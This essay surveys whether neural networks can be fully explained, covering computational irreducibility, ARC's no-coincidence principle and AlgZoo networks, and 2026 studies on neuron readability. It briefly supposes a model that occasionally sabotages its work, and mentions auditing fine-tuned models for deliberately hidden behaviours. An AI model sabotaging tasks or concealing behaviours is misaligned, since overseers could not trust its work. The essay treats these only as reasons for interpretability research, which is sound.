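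Wolfram concludes that training picks up complicated behaviour that happens to do the job, instead of building mechanisms. This is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He thinks there can be no "general narrative explanation" of what the resulting network does, and that forcing networks to be understandable would probably make them much less powerful.

Wolfram's experiments are good evidence that a training process can find a messy solution when a tidy one exists. They don't show that this usually happens in neural networks, and the addition network, trained in the ordinary way, found a fairly tidy one. Wolfram also judged his solutions largely by looking at pictures of them, which can miss structure. The networks that multiply modulo a prime also looked messy until someone put the numbers in the right order.

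Even if language models are irreducible, that only rules out shortcuts that predict every detail of their behaviour. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that describe cellular automata on a larger scale, where one new cell stands for several old ones. As *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains, simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying. Rules that pass this test exist even for some irreducible automata, and rule 110 turns into a much simpler, predictable system.

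*Prediction* (2010) compares this with the air in an office. Each of its roughly 10^25 molecules follows a chaotic path that nobody could predict beyond a few collisions, but physics still works because physicists ask only for approximate answers. "Approximate" is slightly misleading for the automata, since the new rule leaves out some details but is exact about the ones it keeps.

A short description of a neural network may leave out what people want to know. Wolfram regards "pockets of computational reducibility", where such descriptions are possible, as the one important loophole in his argument. His example is the smooth curve that a large model's error often follows during training, but this regularity may reveal nothing about how the model processes information. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that an irreducible system can obey simple rules on a large scale, but their result does not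 establish whether a language model obeys any that concern, say, its honesty.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the weights of today's most advanced models fill terabytes, while people would like an explanation that fits in short-term memory, which might be a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. They argue that if one existed, it would suggest that the model could be far smaller and more efficient, and that such a complex system was unnecessary.

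Some networks' behaviour does have a short explanation. The addition network does a job that one line of code could do, so a large file doesn't prove that the method inside is complex. Language models are much less likely to have a short explanation, because they can repeat far more facts, such as birth dates and the names of villages, than a paragraph could contain. But a paragraph might explain how the model looks them up, just as a librarian can explain a catalogue without reciting it.

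Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is also very strict. Olah hoped for a translation that might be as long as the Linux kernel. Programmers read the part of the kernel they need, and none of them keeps all of it in mind at once.

The more serious part of the AI Frontiers essay's argument is that a short explanation captures the main pattern but loses the edge cases, which are often where the risks arise. The complexity gap theorem guarantees that a short enough explanation will get some cases wrong, but not that those cases matter. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing molecules. This may well be good advice, but it doesn't solve the problem they raise, because a description of the large patterns also leaves out edge cases.

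### Explanatory optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture the opposite, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain kind of intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Both allow for concepts that people don't have yet. "Alien concepts" would count against both forms. These are concepts that matter to the model but that people could never grasp, even with effort and a good translation. The unnamed quality in the hum of the pumps wouldn't be alien if engineers could learn to hear it.

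They acknowledge that they give no argument for the conjecture, and they leave it to others to define which intelligences it covers. But their paper contains ideas that could be used to argue for it. A network can generalise, or do well on new inputs, only if the data have regularities and the network has learned them. Those regularities make the data compressible. On the account of understanding they favour, someone who understands a set of observations has a compressed description from which to reproduce them or predict new ones.

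This argument doesn't establish its conclusion, for two reasons. First, a network that generalises is a compressed description of its data, but there may be no shorter description of the network itself. Second, a shorter description may not help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point themselves with the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original file but not obviously easier to understand.

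They also draw an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But simulating something is very different from understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could work through a language model's calculations by hand and learn next to nothing about it.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, conjecture more cautiously that if a model appears to have scientific or predictive value, something about it must be explainable or at least partly interpretable. This is much easier to believe, but the part we can explain or interpret might be very small.

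### The no-coincidence principle

A different kind of optimism comes from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers holds that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He calls this the no-coincidence principle. An example given by Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, is the number

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

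which is less than a million millionth away from a whole number. An arbitrary combination of e, π and a square root has almost no chance of coming that close. But number theorists can write this one as a series that begins with 640320³ and 744, and all the remaining terms are tiny.

Mathematicians' experience with many such cases supports the principle. How strongly is hard to judge, because they treat an unexplained coincidence as an open problem rather than as an exception to the principle.

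Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, want to apply the principle to neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors than one with random weights. This is a surprising fact about a computation, so it ought to have a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the idea as a precise conjecture about circuits that reversibly scramble a string of 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output ending in five zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random scrambling, the chance that none of them did would be less than one in a hundred trillion.

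The conjecture is that some fast checking program can recognise reasons for this coincidence. For every circuit with the property, some string of advice makes the program accept it, while for 99% of random circuits no string does. The program may accept a circuit that lacks the property, so the advice is weaker than a proof.

A reason in this sense is still more than good evidence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) illustrates the difference with a circuit that outputs 1 in each of a thousand random tests. The tests are strong evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, but they don't explain why, and the results would be the same if someone had deliberately scrambled the circuit's design. A short proof would show which properties of the circuit are responsible for this behaviour, and therefore how one could alter the circuit while preserving it.

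Even if the conjecture is true, people might not be able to understand the reason. The advice can be longer than the circuit, as long as its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and it needn't have a natural interpretation. The Alignment Research Center says it isn't looking for explanations that people can understand, and it doesn't think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. The network that memorised a million coin tosses also satisfies the principle, since the stored list is the reason for its success.

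In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the odds that people can find them for neural networks with reasonable effort at less than even. He says the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random maths problems is currently to run it and count.

### Short, exact and readable

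Several of these arguments rely on the assumption that short explanations are readable. Rao counts a function as interpretable if its shortest program is below some length limit, and Gambhir and colleagues also compare interpretability to description length. But rule 110 takes only eight bits to write down, and nobody can tell from those bits what the pattern will look like after a thousand steps. The shortest programs may often be especially hard to read, because they leave out names, examples and repetition, which help readers but take up space. The surname network, by contrast, has a long explanation made up of easy rules. So even if someone proved that a language model has no short explanation, it might still have a long one that people could consult piece by piece.

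An exact explanation of a language model is very unlikely to be short, if only because it would have to contain so many facts. The theorems set no useful limit on how short an approximate explanation can be, unless the model behaves almost at random. Suppose that a page of text correctly predicted 99% of a model's answers. The page would be very useful to someone who wanted to know how the model usually works. But if the model answered a billion questions a day, the page would be wrong about ten million of them. It could be worthless to someone who feared that the model might occasionally sabotage its work, because every act of sabotage might be among those ten million. Researchers can't determine by general argument how many of a real network's answers a short explanation would get wrong, or which ones. They have to examine the network's internal workings, which is easiest to do thoroughly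 when the network is very small.

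## Can a network with a few hundred parameters be fully explained?

A very small network trained on a simple task has hardly any facts to store, unlike a language model, so it ought to be much easier to explain. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights). The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32. Its researchers have put a lot of effort into one with 432 but have not managed to explain it.

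The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the right answer is the first position. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and update the same few neurons after each. If h stands for the neurons' activations and x₀, x₁ and so on for the numbers, the whole calculation is

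h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W·hₜ + u·xₜ)

scores = V·hₙ

The weights in u bring in the new number, those in W carry over the activations from the step before, and those in V turn the final activations into a score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d neurons for lists of n numbers has d + d² + nd weights. That is 10 weights for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers. The numbers in each list come from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of them are negative.

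### What ARC counts as an explanation

A programmer could write a function for this task in a few lines, but that wouldn't explain why a particular set of 432 weights gives the right answer 95.3% of the time. ARC therefore asks for a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance, meaning one deduced from the weights instead of extrapolated from trial runs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* states that "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but illustrates it with a case like this one. Suppose a network takes 20-bit strings, of which there are about a million, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries a hundred strings and gets 1 every time. Someone who treated these results like an opinion poll would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to about 0.0001, the contribution of those hundred strings, until someone found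 a reason in the weights for the other strings to give 1 too.

A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, one could estimate without looking at the weights that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10% of the time. One of ARC's two ways of scoring estimates is to compare them with random sampling. A mechanistic method matches sampling if its mean squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from a thousand random runs is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, and one from a hundred thousand runs by about 0.07. Since any one estimate could be right by luck, ARC averages the error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match sampling, given suitable advice about the network.

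The other score is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out. It measures surprise in bits. A fair coin that lands heads carries one bit, ten heads in a row carry ten, and in general an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p). The score is a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The explanation receives a penalty for everything it relies on that could have turned out otherwise, plus a penalty for how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation.

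ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without any explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noting this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. The lower half of the circuit also mirrors the upper half, with AND and OR swapped and the NOTs placed so that the two halves always give opposite results. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR is too, and no surprise remains. Checking the mirror image takes 22 bits, for a total of 23.

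By ARC's standard, people fully understand a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes ten bits. A network with no short explanation can still meet this standard. Writing down a list of a million coin tosses takes a million bits, but finding weights that reproduce the list takes about as many, so the list would be a full explanation of a network that memorised it.

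The number of bits depends on which alternatives one considers possible. Identifying an OR gate counts as one bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but four bits if it could have been any of the sixteen two-input gates. No standard list of alternatives exists for a trained network, so the totals are partly a matter of judgment.

A commenter on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* pointed out that the circuit's behaviour was known from checking every input, which is impossible for most real networks, and asked how one would find the fact to be explained in those cases. The reply was that one could establish a weaker fact by sampling, explain that, and see what else the explanation implies. For instance, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best one for the fact that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time, and it implies that the circuit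 always outputs TRUE.

### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks compares two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. Its method is easiest to follow in a perfect version that ARC wrote by hand. One neuron receives each number unchanged, and the other receives it with the sign reversed. At the second step, each neuron also adds the other's previous activation and subtracts its own. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the activations after the first number are 3 and 0. After the second, the first neuron gets 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second gets −1 + 3 − 0 = 2. An active second neuron means that the second number is smaller, and an active first neuron means that the first number is smaller.

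The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, once its neurons have the same scale, but the sizes of its weights are slightly off. To work out what this costs, ARC used the fact that a ReLU network is linear for as long as the same neurons stay active. Each pair (x₀, x₁) is a point on a plane, and rays from the origin divide the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is

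Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but differ from wedge to wedge. The network picks the second position when Δ is positive, and this should happen exactly when x₀ is larger than x₁. In four of the wedges, the inequality between a₀ and a₁ pushes Δ towards the right answer, so the network makes no mistakes there. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, where a₀ and a₁ would have to be equal for a perfect result. They agree to about one part in 2,048.

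The network can therefore go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal, such as 1.0000 and 1.0002. On the plane, these pairs form two thin slivers, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Pairs from the bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate should be

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate in test runs and took only a few operations. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

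In ARC's count of the surprise, the signs of the ten weights account for 10 bits, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 accounts for 4. Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four safe wedges adds another 4. The two near-equalities add 11 bits each, since a match to one part in 2,048 is as unlikely as eleven heads in a row. The total is 40 bits, and hardly any surprise remains after that. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation in training, which probably had to bring the nearly equal coefficients so close together. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, so even for this network the claim of full understanding is a little uncertain.

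### Thirty-two parameters

Checking every region one by one soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC considers this approach inadequate even for the network with four neurons and three numbers, which is right 98.5% of the time.

ARC's researchers shortened the work by using approximate symmetries, which are changes that leave the network almost the same. The handmade network for two numbers has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the activations of its two neurons, so any result for a positive first number also covers the negative case. In the network with 32 parameters, the symmetries are only approximate, and researchers can choose how many to rely on. ARC made two estimates, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation.

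The paper reports roughly matching the efficiency of sampling in this way, and describes the network as more or less fully understood, though with less certainty than before. It also presents an improved, handwritten version that is right 99.99% of the time. Still, 22 extra parameters were enough to reduce a huge advantage over sampling to roughly none.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

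Sixteen neurons, each on or off at each of ten steps, can produce as many as 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most of these never occur, but too many remain to examine one at a time. So ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function, as interpretability researchers usually do.

It found two, numbered 2 and 4, that take almost no input from the other neurons. When a new number x comes in, they change roughly like this:

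new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. With the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, they hold 0 and 0.5 after the first number, 0.5 and 0.7 after the second, and 1.2 and 0 after the third.

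Neurons 6 and 7 build on these two:

new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

After the same three numbers, neuron 7 holds 0.9, the overall maximum of 1.2 minus the latest number, 0.3. Neuron 6 leaves out the 1.2, so its maximum is 0.5, and it holds 0.5 minus 0.3, or 0.2. In general, neuron 6 leaves out the second-to-last number, and neuron 1, which combines the other four, leaves out the number before that. ARC calls these features leave-one-out maxima. They are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

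ARC extended the idea to a handmade network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. This network would do very well on Gabriel Goh's test as a readable replacement for the trained network. But it has 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to anything in the handmade network.

Five of the neurons are readable because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other eleven have many substantial connections, so nobody can study them in small isolated groups. The formulas above are also only approximately right, because the weights are close to 1, −1 or 0 but not equal to them. Each small error feeds into the next step, and the errors matter more for neurons like neuron 1 that depend on several others. ARC has not worked out the combined effect of these errors, so it has no adequate estimate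 of the accuracy and regards the explanation as incomplete. It challenged others to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough.

### What readers found

Two readers described their attempts in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their inputs closely fit a simple formula, a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The fit had an R² of 0.992 (1 would be perfect), but about 0.95 for some subsets of the data. This reader only partly understood how the network's weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

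The other reader, Martin Keane, first set every number in the list to zero except the two largest. The network was then always right, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron hurt the accuracy badly. Keane also found that the sixteen activations together move along a spiral as the network reads the list. The output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position in the list. A correction about a quarter as large separates lists in which the largest number comes first from lists in which the second-largest does.

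ARC replied encouragingly but asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. He then got closer to a deduction by finding that the set of active neurons is quite stable once a large number has come in. While that set stays the same, all the remaining steps combine into a single linear one, so for each pair of positions he could calculate the final activations from the two largest numbers. But his formula leaves out every other number, and the network makes no mistakes when only those two are present, so the formula as he posted it can't account for the 4.7% of ordinary lists that the network gets wrong.

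None of the posts ARC had listed by mid-November 2026 contains a solution. The posts after *AlgZoo* are mostly about other estimation problems, and a public contest that ARC set up with the company AIcrowd uses non-recurrent networks with random weights. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder, because using the same weights at every step gives structure more opportunity to develop.

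### Why has nobody explained it?

The failure is weak evidence that no explanation exists. People have so far found only familiar things in the network, such as running maxima and angles on a spiral, but familiar parts may be the ones people find first. Complete explanations of other small recurrent networks exist. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that automatically turns such networks into short Python programs, and it solved 32 of the 62 algorithmic tasks tested. The method first converts the network into a finite state machine, a list of separate states with rules for moving between them. It's not obvious how to do this for a network that has to compare numbers of any size.

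I find it more plausible that the test is too strict, at least for people who want to know how the network works.

 

A simple account of maxima and spirals shows why the network is usually right. Explaining why its accuracy is 95.3% rather than 99% requires adding up the effects of hundreds of slightly inexact weights, and there may be no quicker way to describe those effects than to calculate them. Researchers accepted a looser standard for the addition network, whose explanation predicts which deletions will reduce accuracy. ARC has already relaxed the standard once, when it gave up on formal proofs for large networks because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts, including interactions that are incidental to the behaviour.

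The test is still worth keeping because, even with an R² of 0.992, the unexplained part could be harmless or could cause most of the network's mistakes. Researchers have to find out which in order to derive the accuracy. However, passing the test wouldn't guarantee that people understood the network, and ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as "interpretability".

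Lack of effort is probably part of the answer too. ARC thinks the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones, and only two outsiders posted detailed attempts under its challenge. But more work of the same kind may not be enough. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano points out that mathematicians have explained by hand the phenomena they found by hand, whereas an automatic training process finds the behaviour of neural networks. He hopes a similar process can find the explanations. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) that ARC didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate. He added that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

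ARC argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. But the small network may be unusually messy because it is small, which would fit Chris Olah's conjecture about models with too little capacity. ARC's tidy, handmade solution takes 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16. A language model has more than enough neurons for the handmade solution. Training networks with 22 or more neurons on the same task would take little compute and would show whether they come closer to that solution.

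## Are the parts of large models readable?

ARC could label only five of the sixteen neurons in its network. A large language model can have more than a million neurons, and until recently most researchers expected nearly all of them to be at least as hard to read. Three studies from October and November 2026 argue instead that a few words are enough to describe most neurons.

Evidence supported the older view. InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, became harder to read in its later layers, and researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last one. AlexNet, the older classifier in Olah's conjecture, seemed no easier to read. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most.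 In a user study, people found the most important components easier to interpret than the most important neurons.

Language models seemed even less readable. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Most of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that he and many others had misread the evidence.

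### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report by MIT Technology Review. This is plausible for a cat's face and a car's bonnet, but it's less obvious how it covers the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also listed. People can find some resemblance between almost any two things if they look for one, so a better test would be to show the neuron V shapes that have nothing to do with cats or cars.

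Cammarata's other correction is easier to check. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best validation of their small networks was whether the predictions matched what people had observed about polysemantic neurons. If people misread those neurons, the superposition hypothesis loses some of its support, although there is other evidence for it.

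Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy last layer to the network's architecture. He kept the network's size and training data the same and retrained it with ordinary improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he counts 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts. For example, one had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for each kind.

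That is evidence against part of Olah's conjecture, which held that networks with too little capacity use confused concepts. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar concepts. InceptionV1 learns to sort photographs into categories that people have chosen and named, and its last layer is closest to those names, so the neurons there are the most likely to match human concepts. The original network shows that even these neurons don't match automatically, but a readable last layer in an image classifier is little evidence about a network trained on data nobody has sorted.

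Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization as an explanation for neurons that still seem to have several jobs. A neuron first responds to one thing, then also to something related to it, then to something related to that, and so on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone would have to follow the neuron's training to see how "iy" led to "do it yourself", because the two triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron.

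If this is right, the things a neuron responds to aren't grouped arbitrarily, as they could be under superposition, and a researcher can hope to work out why they are together. But knowing the group's history isn't quite the same as knowing what the neuron means, because a reader who knows how "iy" led to "do it yourself" still has to remember both and can't predict the next offshoot from the history.

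Cammarata's figures for language models come from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 40,000 to 80,000 of them would still not be understood.

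As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the figure changes with how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. The audit can also miss connections between activations. Some of the same neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. In his essay, a neuron is "readable" if an investigator looks at its strong activations and judges that they belong together.

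Christopher Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. Cammarata's own label, "a working hypothesis", is similar. Potts made the remark in October, before Cammarata's colleagues had published their measurements.

### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published those measurements, made on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They named three results that would have counted against their claim: single neurons rarely having an identifiable role, neurons responding strongly to a range of inputs that no short description covers, or descriptions being too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron is active. Naming these results makes the paper much easier to assess than the essay.

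Tigges and colleagues first examined how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description of the neuron can focus on those cases.

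Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits without training a second network.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues' 92.2% figure excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and was left untouched. If that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

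inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It rises in the other three families of ordinary, undivided models too, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times. So larger models are sparser in proportion but leave a reader with more neurons to read. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't checked this for Goodfire's model and says the same may not hold there.

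A small rise in average loss can also hide a large change in rare cases. Suppose the average loss is 2, and removing the weak activations ruins the model's predictions on one token in 10,000, adding 10 to the loss each time. The average would rise by 0.001, or 0.05%, which nobody would notice within a rise of 2.9%.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They sorted these small circuits into groups called modes. One neuron deals mainly with Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for overwhelmingly more of the effect than the others. Grouping by circuit is better than judging whether the triggering texts seem related, because unrelated-looking texts may drive the same computation and similar texts may drive different ones. Researchers must still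 decide how similar two circuits have to be to belong to one mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each, and other tests measured how much the descriptions could predict. In the detection test, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy, because the description "American geography" would probably distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones almost as well as "Colorado" would. If a neuron were active in only one passage in a hundred, a judge that misjudged 5% of the passages where it was active and 5% of the rest would give about five false alarms for every correct detection.

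The simulation test is harder because the description has to be right about how strongly a neuron is active as well as when. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones that a language model had guessed token by token from the description. Errors in the guesses count in proportion to their effect on the model. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that the method could at best have undone. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the method could undo at most 0.08 of that, the guesses would undo about 0.058.

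Text written to match the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Because the text was new, this is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to. It doesn't show that the descriptions are complete, because a neuron could also respond to something else that nobody tested.

Scores like these need to be compared with scores from networks that have learned nothing. Researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of places they had looked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.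 A neuron with random weights still responds to some words more than others, so a description of it might pass a detection test. The results on loss are less open to this objection, because switching off a neuron can't damage an ability to predict text that a random network doesn't have.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers have mostly described a neuron by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what it contributes. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program and published it on 23 November. In the models they studied, a neuron's contribution is

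activation = SiLU(g) × u

contribution = activation × w

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the neuron is nearly inactive unless g is positive. Training fixes the list of numbers w. The input changes only how much of w the neuron adds to the model's running total, or subtracts from it if u is negative.

Shone and Dunlap read w with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens measures how small changes at one layer affect what the model is ready to put into words later, and averages this effect over many positions in text. It produces a list of words that a contribution makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add a lot of noise to the average.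 They built a version that mostly discards those positions and reads intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who studied only its inputs could easily call it polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

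Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model, though earlier work had given reason to doubt this. Facts were spread out but still readable. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

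A neuron counts as readable here if the words it promotes on a given occasion belong together, so the 1% doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of thing. The John neuron responds to two and would still pass. The half of the description that covers which words a neuron promotes is probably more useful to someone who wants to know what the neuron does to an answer. Someone who wants to know when it will do so needs the other half, and "when the next word might be John" explains little about how the model recognises a password cracker.

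The J-lens also shares a weakness of natural language autoencoders, because it puts everything into words, even a concept for which people have none.

Readable neurons have practical uses. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models.

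### How much of a model is this?

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate could be right even if 90% of neurons have one main job, because the two figures needn't measure the same thing. A neuron in a large model has thousands of incoming weights, and a label such as "the Titanic" accounts for very few of them. In ARC's own small network, the formulas for five neurons were much more exact than any of Goodfire's descriptions, but ARC still didn't regard those neurons as fully explained. By that standard, Hilton could accept all of Cammarata's labels and keep his estimate.

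Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the addition network, called the essay interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. In response to the general reaction, Cammarata said some people had taken his claims too far. He said the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

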